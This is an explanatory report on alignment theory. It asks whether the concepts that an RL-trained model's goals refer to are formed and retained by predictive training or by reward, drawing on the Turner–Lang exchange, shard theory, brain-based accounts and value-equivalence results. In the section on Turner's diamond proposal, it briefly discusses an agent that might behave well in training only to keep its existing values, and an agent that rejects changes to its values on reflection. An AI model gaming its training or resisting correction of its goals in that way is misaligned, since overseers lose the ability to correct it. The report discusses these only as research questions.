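# Do value-relevant concepts in RL-trained models come from world modeling or from reward?

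## What the question asks and how it can be tested

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI system by scoring its behavior and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. A system trained this way may come to pursue something. It can seek diamonds or avoid harm only if something inside it tracks diamonds or harm. A concept, in this sense, is a pattern in a neural network's activations (the numbers its units pass forward as they process an input) that tracks some feature of the world and that later computation can use. The concept is value-relevant if the system's goals or preferences refer to it. Most large AI systems learn both by predicting text or other data and by earning reward, and researchers disagree about which of the two supplies the value-relevant concepts. The answer bears on which stage of training developers would have to change to alter what a model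 pursues.

A short exchange between alignment researchers Alex Turner and Leon Lang shows where the disagreement lies. Turner's 2022 essay *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* sketches how developers might train an agent to value diamonds. The agent first learns to predict a large body of data, and later earns reward for getting near diamonds. In notes on the essay, Lang asked what it could mean for reward to credit the diamond concept. Turner replied that policy gradient, a standard rule for turning reward into weight changes, credits the circuit that recognizes diamonds and thereby retains the concept in the network's weights. Lang had instead thought that the circuit stays because it helps to predict the world, and that the reward updates have nothing to do with its existence. Turner's next reply addressed a different part of Lang's comment and left this disagreement unresolved.

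Their disagreement is narrow and concerns retention, meaning what keeps the diamond concept in the network once it is there. Neither doubts how the concept first arises (formation). In Turner's scheme, predicting the data produces it before the first reward arrives. A network could have an excellent concept of diamonds and still pursue shininess, so a further question is attachment, or what makes the agent's goal refer to diamonds when gems and shiny objects turn up in many of the same places.

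The answers may differ. Prediction could form a concept and reward could attach a goal to it, while neither does much to maintain it, since weights mostly stay the same when no training signal acts on them. Turner's scheme also continues predictive training alongside the reward. If the diamond concept survived in such an agent, that wouldn't favor either man's account, because prediction and reward would both have been acting on the same circuit. Separating their effects requires a setup in which only one of them is present.

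Turner's essay uses "world model" for the machinery and concepts that an agent learns through prediction, which settles by definition how a world model forms. This report uses the term for any internal structure that represents the state of the environment and how it changes, whatever training produced it.

### Learning from prediction and learning from reward

In predictive training, a network receives part of some data and has to guess the rest. A language model reads text and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) writes the quantity that the model maximizes as a sum over the text:

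log P(x₁ | x₀) + log P(x₂ | x₀, x₁) + … + log P(x_T | x₀, …, x_T₋₁)

Nobody has to label anything, and the model's own behavior does not affect what it reads.

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives observations from an environment and follows a policy, a rule that turns its internal state into a choice of action. The environment responds, and a reward function scores the result. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the aim as finding a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. The reward does not indicate which action is right, so the agent has to try actions to find out what rewards they bring.

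Large language models go through the two kinds of training in order. The long first stage, pretraining, is predictive and produces a base model, which continues text rather than answering anyone. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL for language models, points out that a base model given a quiz question may well produce another quiz question. All later training is called post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers; preference tuning, which uses people's judgments of which answers are better; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the outcome, for instance whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. SFT is also predictive, although its data are examples of behavior that developers want.

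Other agents start with random weights and are trained only on reward. They make a cleaner test of how concepts form, because any concept they learn cannot have come from pretraining. Even in these agents, prediction and reward are not fully separate. Many RL methods train a critic, a part of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come, and Murphy notes that the critic and the policy commonly share one network with two outputs. An agent that learns "from reward alone" may therefore also be learning to predict, though what it predicts is reward. Murphy also cites work that recommends two separate networks, on the grounds that the policy and the critic need different kinds of features.

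### What each signal does to a feature

The Turner–Lang disagreement becomes more tractable once one writes down what reward does to a single feature inside a network. Suppose an agent has one decision to make: approach an object or leave it alone. The last layer of its network holds a list of feature values, f(x), computed from the input x. One of them might be the diamond concept. The policy multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, the logit:

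z = w·f(x)

It then converts that score into a probability of approaching, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose the agent approaches. Let A be the advantage, which measures how much better the action turned out than expected. Policy gradient moves the network's weights in the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, by an amount proportional to A. If the action turned out worse than expected, A is negative and the update makes the action less likely.

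Working backwards from the action takes two steps. The log-probability of approaching changes with the logit at the rate 1 − p. For two-way choices in general the rate is a − p, where a is 1 if the agent acted and 0 if it did not, a formula that *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) uses for policies that decide when to stop a process. The logit, in turn, changes with the features at the rate w. Multiplying these together with the advantage gives the signal that reaches the features:

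A(1 − p)w

If the agent left the object alone, the signal is −Apw.

The last factor matters most here. If the policy does not use a feature, the feature's weight is zero and reward cannot directly sharpen, repair or protect it, however good the concept is and however much reward the agent collects. Turner's claim about retention can therefore hold only for concepts that already influence the agent's decisions, a condition his essay states. Lang's explanation or simple inertia must account for every other concept in the network.

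The policy can start to read a feature it previously ignored because the same update also changes the weights. Each weight changes by an amount proportional to A(1 − p)f(x), which can be positive even when the weight is zero. Suppose two features, a diamond and a blue wall, are both active at strength 1, with weights 2 and 0. The logit is 2 and p is about 0.88. If approaching earns an advantage of 1, the diamond feature receives a signal of about 0.24 and the wall feature receives none, but both weights receive the same push of about 0.12. After one step the policy has begun to read the wall, even though the wall did not contribute to the reward. If the agent also meets blue walls where approaching is not rewarded, later updates will tend to cancel this change. If blue walls and diamonds always occur together, the reward cannot distinguish them, which is a simple case of the problem of attachment.

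Reward also pushes a feature toward predicting whether approaching is rewarded, not toward accuracy as such. It pushes a feature with positive weight up when approaching is rewarded and down when leaving is rewarded. If flawed diamonds never brought reward, a diamond concept under this pressure would tend to stop responding to them.

The strength of the push varies a good deal over training. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025) derives the same factor for the case of many possible actions: the chosen action's logit moves in proportion to the advantage A times one minus that action's probability. That multiplier is 0.9 for an action the agent takes 10% of the time, 0.5 at 50% and 0.1 at 90%. The advantage also shrinks, because an agent that reliably reaches the diamond is doing about as well as expected. On this arithmetic, once a habit is established, reward does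 little to the concepts behind it until performance drops. If the diamond concept deteriorates and the agent starts to miss diamonds, the signal grows again and restores the concept.

Now attach a second output to the same features, one that predicts whether a glint will appear in the next camera frame. Let u be its weights, q the probability it gives, and y the outcome, 1 or 0. The signal that a standard prediction loss sends to the features is

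(y − q)u

and the reward signal, in the same notation, is

A(a − p)w

Both signals travel only through weights that already read the feature. In a language model, these weights are the output head, a large matrix that turns the final hidden state into one logit per token. *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (Murugan, 2026) explains that the hidden state receives the transpose of that matrix times the error in the logits. Any part of the error outside the directions that the head reads does not reach the hidden state, but it still trains the head. When Murugan removed that part from the head's updates in a small model, the validation loss rose from 2.26 to 2.89, the most damaging intervention in that set of experiments. Prediction, like reward, seems to depend heavily on an output learning to read new directions, which can then carry signals back.

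The two signals correct a feature under different conditions. In the prediction signal, y comes from the world, and the feature is corrected whenever the forecast is off, even if what it forecasts has no bearing on what the agent should do. In the reward signal, a is the agent's own choice, and there is no correction if the choice went exactly as well as expected. Prediction also gives far more detailed feedback. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) describes the error at each token as the full list of predicted probabilities minus a list with a 1 at the correct token and 0 everywhere else, so every item in a vocabulary of many thousands contributes. RL on a language model typically supplies one score at the end of a response. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that this score does not show which tokens or reasoning steps earned it, and describes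 methods that score intermediate steps to compensate.

This gives some reason to expect prediction to form more concepts than reward does, at least where the data are rich. Reward could still form some, because training on reward puts some pressure on an agent to represent what it needs to know to earn it. The formula does not determine how much effect that pressure has.

Language models also differ from Turner's imagined agent, which has a separate action head that must learn to read the diamond concept before reward can affect that concept. A language model's actions are tokens, and the same head produces them during pretraining and RL. When RL begins, the policy therefore already uses the representations that were useful for next-token prediction. If RL puts an existing representation to new use, which we can call recruitment, this should happen most easily in a pretrained language model.

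A feature in a deep network counts as read if it affects the action through any path to the output. Because features share weights, an update aimed at one can indirectly disturb others. Reward training can therefore damage an unread concept without helping it, and we can only find out how often this happens by experiment.

### Finding a concept and testing its role

The usual first step is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property, such as whether a diamond is in view, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain information about the property. But a flexible probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word type a random label, which a probe can get right only by memorizing, and compared the probe's accuracy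 on this control task with its accuracy on the real one. They tested probes for parts of speech on ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe's result on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe also does well by memorizing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a failed probe does not show that a concept is missing, because the probe may be unable to read the form in which the network stores it.

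Even if the probe passes its controls, the network may not use what the probe reads. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example. A label is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and a model scores two options. Option zero always scores 0, while option one scores −2 when the label is 0 and −1 when it is 1. The model always picks option zero because its score is higher, although anyone can read the label exactly from option one's score.

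A trained agent can also encode information that it shows no sign of using. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained small recurrent networks from scratch to steer a hidden machine into an accepting state. The agent chose about half of the symbols that drove the machine, and the rest were random. In one task, the sequence of symbols had to end in 1000. A linear probe identified the machine's hidden state with an accuracy 62 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common state, but the agent achieved only 41% of the best possible success rate. In a related task, where the sequence had to end in 101, Allchin edited the activations along the direction that encoded the state and checked whether the agent's action changed to match. Across five training runs, it did so in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for edits of the same size in a random direction.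 Two of the five runs were no better than random, so the same training procedure produced some agents that acted on the encoded state and others that showed no sign of doing so.

Allchin's edit is a form of steering, which means adding a direction to the activations and watching whether behavior shifts. Researchers often get the direction by averaging the activations in each of two sets of cases, such as requests a model refuses and requests it accepts, and subtracting one average from the other. If adding the direction reliably changes the behavior in the expected way, the direction has causal influence. This result is weaker evidence about the mechanism. Barez and colleagues point out that one added direction can affect several features at once, and that a direction found on one set of inputs may fail on another.

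Ablation, by contrast, deletes something from the network, often the single direction that a probe found. Researchers then commonly take a small drop in performance as proof that the network did not need the concept. Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that this inference fails because the deletion leaves the information in place. If a network stores the same bit in two coordinates, for example, deleting the first stops the old probe from working, but a new probe can read the bit from the second with no loss. Jiang trained new probes after the deletion, in small networks and in larger pretrained ones, and they recovered the original accuracy in every case he checked. A large drop is also unreliable evidence, because deleting one direction on a bracket-counting task reduced a model's accuracy by nearly a third even though the bracket depth remained fully decodable.

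Jiang's remedy is to keep finding and deleting directions until no linear probe beats chance. Deleting all of these directions reduced two pretrained models' relative accuracy by 71% and 89%, while deleting equally large random sets of directions reduced it by under 3%. Most of the models' performance on the task depended on representations that had seemed unused. Deleting a single direction is therefore weak evidence that a network ignores a concept. Even the repeated procedure removes only information that a linear probe can find.

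None of these methods can show, from a finished model alone, which stage of training produced a concept, so researchers compare checkpoints, copies of the network saved at different points in training. They might probe a language model before and after RL, or use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few recurring features, to look for features present in only one checkpoint. Barez and colleagues describe several ways this comparison can mislead. The direction that represents a concept can rotate during fine-tuning, which makes an old feature look new. The same rotation makes a probe trained on one checkpoint less accurate on another, which can be mistaken for forgetting. A feature that seems absent from the earlier model may have been there in a form that the method missed. Barez and colleagues advise treating supposedly new features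 as hypotheses until further tests confirm them. To claim that RL created a concept, researchers need to show at least that a new probe trained on the pre-RL model cannot find it there.

Testing retention requires a different comparison. The most direct design starts several training runs from the same checkpoint and trains them differently from there. One run could continue with both reward and prediction and another with reward alone, while the experimenter tracks the diamond concept in each. If the concept decayed only in the run without prediction, that would support Lang's explanation. If it decayed in neither, the experimenter would still need to find out whether reward was maintaining it or nothing had disturbed it, for example by tracking a second concept that the policy does not use.

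Attachment is the hardest of the three to establish, because a concept can drive behavior without being something the agent pursues. Turner's essay mentions a rule that stray rewards might reinforce, "if near a wall, turn around." An agent with that rule has a concept of walls and acts on it. A probe would find the concept, erasing it would change the agent's path, and steering along it would make the agent turn in an empty room. The agent would pass every test described so far, even though walls are not among its goals. To show that a goal refers to diamonds, an experimenter has to change the circumstances, by blocking the usual route or offering something shiny in another direction, and check whether the agent's choices still lead to diamonds.

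## The view that prediction forms the concepts and reward chooses among them

One view, often applied to language models, is that reward arrives too late and carries too little information to build many concepts, so it mostly uses those that prediction has already built. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *A case for AI alignment being difficult* argued that fine-tuning does not have to specify human values from scratch, because a base model already represents them well and training only has to give them priority. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023) offers early evidence for the claim about base models, reporting that predictive training alone leads models to represent human wellbeing.

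The argument is that reward gives much less detailed feedback than prediction does. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per episode. If a network already has a million concepts, picking out one of them takes about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million, so a few dozen well-chosen episodes could in principle be enough. Building a diamond detector from random weights means setting many thousands of numbers, which a few dozen bits cannot do. Gradient descent uses data much less efficiently than an ideal learner would, but building the detector should still take far more episodes than selecting an existing one. Reward could build the detector given enough episodes, but by then an agent that also learns by prediction would probably have one.

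This argument does not guarantee that prediction will form the concept developers care about. A predictive network learns best what comes up often or helps to predict many other things, and a distinction that matters a great deal to developers can do little to improve its predictions.

### Turner's diamond proposal

Alex Turner's essay on diamonds describes a whole training process in which prediction forms the concepts and reward chooses among them. It is part of *Shard Theory* (2022), a series by Quintin Pope, Turner and colleagues that treats an agent's values as a collection of "shards", each of which influences its decisions in particular situations. Turner presents the proposal as a plausible story with invented details. The goal is to train an agent that makes a lot of diamonds and may care about other things too. Turner thinks this is much easier than training one that maximizes diamonds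 and nothing else.

Training starts with self-supervised, or predictive, learning on images, text and other data. Turner expects this stage to produce a diamond concept if the natural abstractions hypothesis is right, meaning that the world is structured so that many different learners arrive at the same categories. He also includes more diamonds than usual in the data, which partly closes the gap in the argument from information. One commenter thought he vastly overestimated how natural the diamond category is.

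Developers then give the network a memory and an action head, and train it to imitate people moving around in simulation before transferring it to a real robot. In some of the demonstrations, people walk toward diamonds because they want them. Representing what these people want helps the network predict where they will go, so imitation gives it a second reason to have the concept. Imitation also makes the agent approach diamonds fairly often before it has received any reward. Policy gradient can only reinforce actions the agent takes, so imitation has already helped select which concepts guide the agent's behavior, a role the view assigns to reward.

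Next, the developers reward the agent for going near diamonds. Turner argues that if the network already represents diamonds, the easiest way for the updates to favor approaching them is to add something like "if diamond seen, then move towards it". He points to theoretical work suggesting that networks learn faster along directions similar to those they have already learned. The network would have to build a concept it lacks before it could learn a rule based on that concept.

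A concept of shininess would pass this test as well as a concept of diamonds would, so Turner adds contrasting cases in which the agent loses reward for approaching a sapphire, a group of five chairs, a white shiny object or a small object that is not a diamond. Developers could also inspect which features a diamond activates and adjust the scenes until only the diamond feature separates the rewarded approaches from the penalized ones. Turner wants all this done before the agent knows that it is in training and could behave well merely to keep its existing values.

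The tasks then get harder, from walking up to a diamond to winning simulated chess games and solving mazes. Different tasks reward different skills, but every task ends with a diamond, so Turner expects the shard for acquiring diamonds to gain the most strength overall.

Turner's story fits the view well up to this point, but departs from it on how the agent retains the diamond concept. Continued predictive training may produce more advanced concepts that are alien to people, and Turner expects reward to prevent these from displacing the diamond concept. The agent already gets its reward through that concept, so reward would do little to strengthen a rival. He calls this effect gradient starvation.

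The update formula supports only part of this. Once the agent reliably reaches diamonds, the small advantage keeps the policy from switching to a rival concept, but it also provides little signal to maintain the current one. If continued prediction slowly reshaped the diamond concept without reducing the agent's reward, the reward would not correct the change. Turner adds that a sufficiently intelligent agent would try to preserve the concept for the sake of its goals. A commenter worried that the agent's own effort might be the only thing preventing the stranger concepts, and Turner agreed that his mechanism could fail.

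### Soares's objection

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the proposal would probably not produce an agent that cares about diamonds. He argued that rewarding the agent for difficult tasks would also promote other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Any goal that did form around diamonds would be accompanied by many similar ones, such as glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being close to a diamond rather than there being one. An agent that later reflected on these goals and resolved their conflicts might settle on almost anything, and Soares expected the universe to end up full of something other than diamond.

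Turner did not mind if the agent also came to value understanding the world. He agreed that the diamond shard might not form properly and called this one of the main ways he expected the story to go wrong, though he thought fairly simple interventions could plausibly fix it. He also asked why the neighboring goals should arise instead of the diamond goal rather than alongside it. He was more confident that the agent would keep its values when it reflected on them, because an agent that chooses plans by how many diamonds they lead to will reject a plan to adopt new values that lead to fewer.

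That last argument applies to whatever concept the agent's decisions already depend on, so by the same reasoning an agent whose decisions depend on glitter would keep valuing glitter. The reply therefore succeeds only if the earlier training picked the right concept, and Soares's list of neighboring concepts is a problem for Turner here. The sapphire counts against "gem" and the white object against "shiny", but none of Turner's contrasting cases separates the existence of a diamond from closeness to one, because the agent earns reward by approaching diamonds. In Turner's own story, the finished agent has separate drives to acquire diamonds, be near them, see them and produce them. At one stage it might pass up 100 distant diamonds to look at some nearby. A commenter sympathetic to shard theory expected the agent to prefer cut and polished diamonds over plain slabs, because human labelers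 think of diamonds that way.

Soares's objection mostly doesn't affect the claim that prediction forms the concepts. A good predictive model would also represent glitter and closeness, as well as the labeling process that some critics thought the agent would learn to track. Richer predictive training makes the model more likely to have the intended concept, but it also produces more concepts that could be mistaken for it. The 20-bit estimate depends on every episode being able to rule out half the remaining candidates. That isn't possible when concepts always occur together, like the diamonds and blue walls in the earlier example.

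### Two accounts based on the human brain

Turner's agent is imaginary, but brains also learn from both prediction and reward. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem in *Two subsystems*, the third part of his *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*. He says the Learning Subsystem takes up more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, and learns from scratch during life. He says the Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and that the genome specifies most of its circuits.

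This division creates a problem because the genome can build a circuit that responds to sugar on the tongue, but it cannot specify in advance which neurons will come to represent cake. As a solution, Byrnes proposes a large set of "thought assessors", perhaps hundreds or thousands of small predictors. Each one uses the current state of the world model to learn to predict one signal from the Steering Subsystem, such as salivation or what he calls valence, an overall judgment of good or bad.

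His example is a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake. Before the first bite, the cortex has a concept of eating the cake, but the assessors predict only mild pleasure. The taste goes to both the cortex and the brainstem, and hardwired circuits in the brainstem produce a much stronger reaction. The brainstem corrects the assessors, which from then on predict high valence at the thought of eating the cake. This leads to planning because a definite plan to get the cake scores higher than idly imagining it. Such plans persist and start to control behavior, while thoughts with negative valence are thrown out.

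In Byrnes's account of that first bite, the correction changes the assessors but not the concept of the cake. In the update formula, reward adjusts the weights w but sends no signal back to the features f(x). If brains work this way, prediction is mainly what keeps concepts accurate, which would support Lang's position on retention. The separation is not complete, since Byrnes also says that reward trains which thoughts the cortex tends to produce, and that a person can be motivated to learn about a topic. In that case, reward influences which concepts form by changing what the person observes.

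Byrnes insists that prediction cannot supply the goals. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he writes that a cortex without the Steering Subsystem could only build a world model, which describes how things are, not how they ought to be. He adds that MuZero, a game-playing program that learns a model and plans with it, would emit random outputs forever if its reward were always zero. But MuZero learns its model by predicting rewards, values and its own moves, so without reward it would have little of a world model either, which weakens the example. Byrnes also says that language models are a very different kind of algorithm from the one he describes, and that conclusions about one do not carry over to the other, so his account is poor evidence about language models.

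Beren Millidge gives prediction a larger role. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) argues that human values are mainly linguistic concepts, which people absorb by learning to predict the speech and behavior of those around them. People constantly discuss and judge one another's conduct, so words like "fair" and "cruel" become prominent in the world model. Reward then attaches valence to them, partly through praise and disapproval. Innate rewards for food and shelter are strong, but Millidge thinks these rewards become too sparse to settle most choices once a person has met those needs. The person then asks what they should do, and the world model supplies whatever their culture has associated with "should".

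In Millidge's account, prediction can also change what a person values. He supposes that a learned reward model scores concepts by where they lie in the world model's representation space, so valence spreads from one concept to its neighbors. For example, if the reward model scores each concept by its overlap with concept A, which has earned reward, an unrelated concept B scores 0. If B then appears next to A so often that predictive learning moves B's representation to an overlap of 0.6, B scores 0.6, although B has earned no reward and the reward model has not changed. Millidge thinks this is how most propaganda works, and why people's opinions on logically unrelated political issues are correlated.

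Critics answered that the desire for status persists even when a person is warm and fed. If they are right, innate reward plays a larger part in selecting among concepts than Millidge allows, though the concepts could still come from prediction. Millidge describes his essay as well ahead of the science and almost certainly wrong in many details. He thinks large language models already have sophisticated concepts of human values, but finds it unclear whether RL from human feedback uses those concepts or trains new ones into the model. He guesses that it does some of both.

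### Reward as evidence about values

In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, John Wentworth and David Lorell point out that people say things like "I thought I wanted X", as if they could be mistaken about their own values. They propose that the brain represents its values as latent variables, which it cannot observe directly and has to infer from reward.

They illustrate this with a person who tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, and enjoys them. The pleasant taste raises the person's estimate of how much they value the food. Then the person learns that escamoles are ant larvae, and disgust lowers the estimate. News that the dish is healthy raises it again without any reward, because the person already values health. Finally, the person reflects that humans have a built-in aversion to eating insects, decides that the disgust is weak evidence of what they value,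 and partly reverses the earlier drop.

Statisticians call this last step explaining away. Suppose the person thinks there is a 20% chance that eating larvae really conflicts with their values and, independently, a 10% chance that they have the aversion. Suppose also that either would be enough to cause disgust. The probability of disgust is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%, and feeling it raises the chance of a real conflict to 0.2/0.28, or about 71%. If the person then learns that they have the aversion, the chance of a real conflict falls back to 20%. Policy gradient has no equivalent step, because its update contains no term for why the reward came out as it did.

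The proposal also makes prediction and reward harder to separate. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell say that a person's values exist to the extent that a consistent set of valuations compactly describes the rewards their brain receives. They acknowledge that human rewards might not compress that way. If they do, the brain forms its concept of a sports car by predicting the world, but forms its estimate of how much it values sports cars by predicting reward. Without a stream of rewards, that second kind of prediction would have nothing to explain.

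A latent variable also has to connect to behavior. In a discussion of the proposal, Byrnes asked what would mark one variable in the world model as the value function, so that decisions depend on it rather than on another variable, and what would happen if the model contained no suitable variable. One of the two authors guessed that the part of the brain that models values has much hardwired structure, but said the details were unknown. The same author conceded that people sometimes knowingly act against their values, which suggests that neither the values nor the brain's estimate of them directly controls moment-to-moment decisions.

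Byrnes avoids the problem by placing the value function outside the world model, in the striatum, where the brain's wiring connects it to decisions. A person's idea of their own values is then part of the world model and distinct from the values themselves, just as their mental image of their arm is distinct from the arm. This specifies where valuation happens, but the assessors must still learn which of many correlated concepts to respond to. An ordinary artificial network has no innate circuitry to narrow the choice. Its architecture, earlier training and pattern of rewards must narrow it instead, even though what people value, what they say they value and what they reward will often coincide in the training data.

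## The view that reward decides which concepts form and survive

Training a robot to predict its next camera frame favors representing both the diamond on the table and a lamp blinking in the corner, because both affect the picture. Training it on reward favors representing the lamp only if the lamp affects what the robot should do. The second view of where value-relevant concepts come from holds that this difference largely determines which concepts an agent ends up with. A network has a limited number of weights, and those it uses to track the lamp are not available for telling diamonds from glass. Reward keeps favoring the distinctions that change which action is best, so those should form and sharpen, while others should fade even if the network learned them in earlier predictive training.

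### How reinforcement builds a shard

Shard theory describes how this could work from the first reward onward. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person whose brain produces reward when a friend smiles. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or telling a joke. These thoughts then come up more readily in similar situations and have a lasting influence on the person's decisions.

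David Udell's overview of the theory that Pope and colleagues developed starts with a newborn whose cortex has random connections and produces random movements. When one of these movements gets a lollipop onto the baby's tongue, hardwired circuits react to the sugar by strengthening the computations that were running just beforehand. One of those computations responded to a bright red disk in the middle of the visual field, so the baby becomes more likely to reach for the next red disk. If crying happens to bring a lollipop within reach, reward strengthens the crying too, and the two behaviors become linked. A shard is a collection of such linked computations.

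The hardwired circuits can't identify which computation led to the reward. Udell suggests that they might strengthen everything that began in the last 30 seconds, including stray twitches. Twitches don't reliably lead to sugar, so they gain little over many episodes, while any feature that correlates with sugar gains some influence. The blue-wall feature in the earlier example gained weight in the same way, because it was active when the reward arrived.

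A shard needs a detector for whatever activates it. Udell notes that shards might share detectors, with one world model feeding them all, or each have their own. With separate detectors, reward would build concepts piecemeal, and an agent could have one concept of a red disk for eating and another for play. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* also describes reward as "chiseling cognition into the agent's network," though its main point is that an agent trained this way need not want reward itself.

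Shard theory supports only part of this view, however. Udell thinks reward is too sparse to turn a random network into a capable agent in a complex environment, and expects the most intelligent systems to need predictive learning as well. Pope and Turner's example of a baby who likes juice combines reward and prediction. Reward first teaches the baby to grab a juice pouch it can see. Once prediction has given the baby some idea of what is behind its back, reward can also strengthen turning around when the juice is there. In this example, reward determines which concepts gain control of behavior, but it does not build all of them.

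### Value equivalence

Strengthening what an agent uses doesn't show that the agent can do without everything else. The mathematical argument for that comes from research on agents that plan with a learned model. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a model as a reward function together with the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Suppose that v gives every state a number, an estimate of how much reward will follow. The Bellman operator for a policy π updates this estimate by looking one step ahead:

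(T_π v)(s) = E[r(s, A) + γv(S′)]

Here A is the action that π takes in state s, r is the reward for it, S′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later reward. Applying the operator over and over turns any starting estimate into v_π, the true value of following π. A planner of this kind uses its model only to calculate such updates. Two models are therefore value equivalent for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if they give the same updates:

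T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in V

where T̃_π is the operator calculated with the second model.

For example, suppose an agent is either far from a diamond or next to it, and can walk between the two places in one step. Grabbing the diamond gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A lamp alternates between red and blue at every step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the lamp's color doesn't affect the reward, being next to the diamond is worth 1 to an agent that grabs it as soon as it can, so walking there is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A model that wrongly treats the lamp as always red also gives 0.9, as does a model with no lamp, so the agent can leave the lamp out of its model without losing any reward.

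In a second version of the task, only the reward changes. Grabbing gives a reward of 1 under a red lamp and 0 under a blue one, and ends the episode either way. If the agent is far away and the lamp is red, the lamp will have turned blue by the time the agent walks over, so walking and grabbing is worth 0. The model with the permanently red lamp still values this plan at 0.9, so an agent that trusts it will grab the diamond and get no reward. The right plan is to wait one step before walking, which is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A model with no lamp has to give the state next to the diamond a single value. If it uses the average, 0.5, it values walking at 0.45, when the true value is 0 if the lamp is red and 0.9 if it is blue. The lamp behaves the same way in both versions, but a planner can't ignore it in the second.

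Even in the first version, dropping the lamp is safe only for certain policies. If an agent grabbed the diamond only under a red lamp and otherwise waited, a model would need to include the lamp to predict that policy's value correctly. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions to the two sets never enlarges the set of equivalent models, and that requiring agreement on all policies and functions leaves only the true model. They also calculate how much equivalent models can still differ as these requirements are added. With 100 states and 4 actions, specifying the transitions takes 99 × 100 × 4 = 39,600 independent numbers. Requiring correct updates for 10 independent functions under 4 suitably different policies can still leave up to 36,000 dimensions along which the model can vary.

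Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, weaken the requirement so that a model only has to give the correct final value v_π for each policy in a given set. They show that if part of the state never affects the value of any of these policies, the model can give that part any behavior. They also prove that a model with the correct values for every deterministic policy is enough for optimal planning, even if it gets other things about the environment wrong.

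### From being able to drop a concept to losing it

These theorems show what a model may leave out, but they don't require it to leave anything out. The true model is always value equivalent to itself, so an agent that tracked every lamp in the world would also satisfy the definition. Reward can push concepts out only if keeping them puts the agent at some disadvantage.

Limited capacity is one such constraint, as a small example adapted from one of Grimm and colleagues' proofs shows. From state A, the environment stays in A with probability 0.5, moves to B with probability 0.4 and moves to C with probability 0.1. The model has only one adjustable number, the probability of staying, and splits the remainder equally between B and C. The best predictive fit sets that number to 0.5, which gives B and C 0.25 each. If only reaching B affects value, 0.2 is a better choice. It makes the model less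 accurate overall, since C gets 0.4 instead of 0.1, but it gives B its correct probability of 0.4.

Grimm and colleagues collected data from an agent acting at random in small environments, such as a four-room maze and a pole-balancing task. They used the data to train models of limited complexity, some to predict transitions and others to be value equivalent. Agents that planned with the value-equivalent models generally did better, especially when complexity was tightly limited. The experiments measured the agents' performance, so they support the claim about the best use of limited capacity more directly than the claim that concepts disappear.

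The game-playing program MuZero shows that the principle works at a much larger scale. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how MuZero turns the board or screen into a hidden state, then updates that state for a series of imagined actions. Training runs this process forward five steps and corrects the predicted rewards, values and moves. The training objective doesn't require the hidden state to match the real state or to contain enough information to redraw the screen. MuZero still matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that had the rules built in, at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record across 57 Atari games.

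An agent can therefore become superhuman without learning to predict what it will see. In Go, MuZero's learned model did as well as AlphaZero's perfect one even in searches of ten seconds per move, although training had used searches of about a tenth of a second. To support planning at that depth, MuZero's hidden state probably still had to track a large part of the board, because so much of the board can affect who wins.

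MuZero's objective also penalizes the size of the weights, as is common in deep learning, and this penalty could erase what the agent doesn't use. It shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight lasts only if another part of the objective keeps pushing it away from zero. If each step removes one part in 10,000 of an unsupported weight, about 37% of it remains after 10,000 steps and less than 1% after 50,000. Reward would then help determine which concepts survive because it is one of the few parts of the objective that counteract this shrinkage.

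### The argument from Othello

The boldest version of the view comes from an online discussion about the board game Othello. *Emergent World Representations* reported that a small language model trained to predict legal moves developed an internal representation of the board, without prior knowledge of the rules. A second network, trained to play good moves, seemed to represent the board less well. To get both a good representation and good play, one reader suggested training a network on legal moves first, freezing the layers that represent the board, and training new layers on top to play well.

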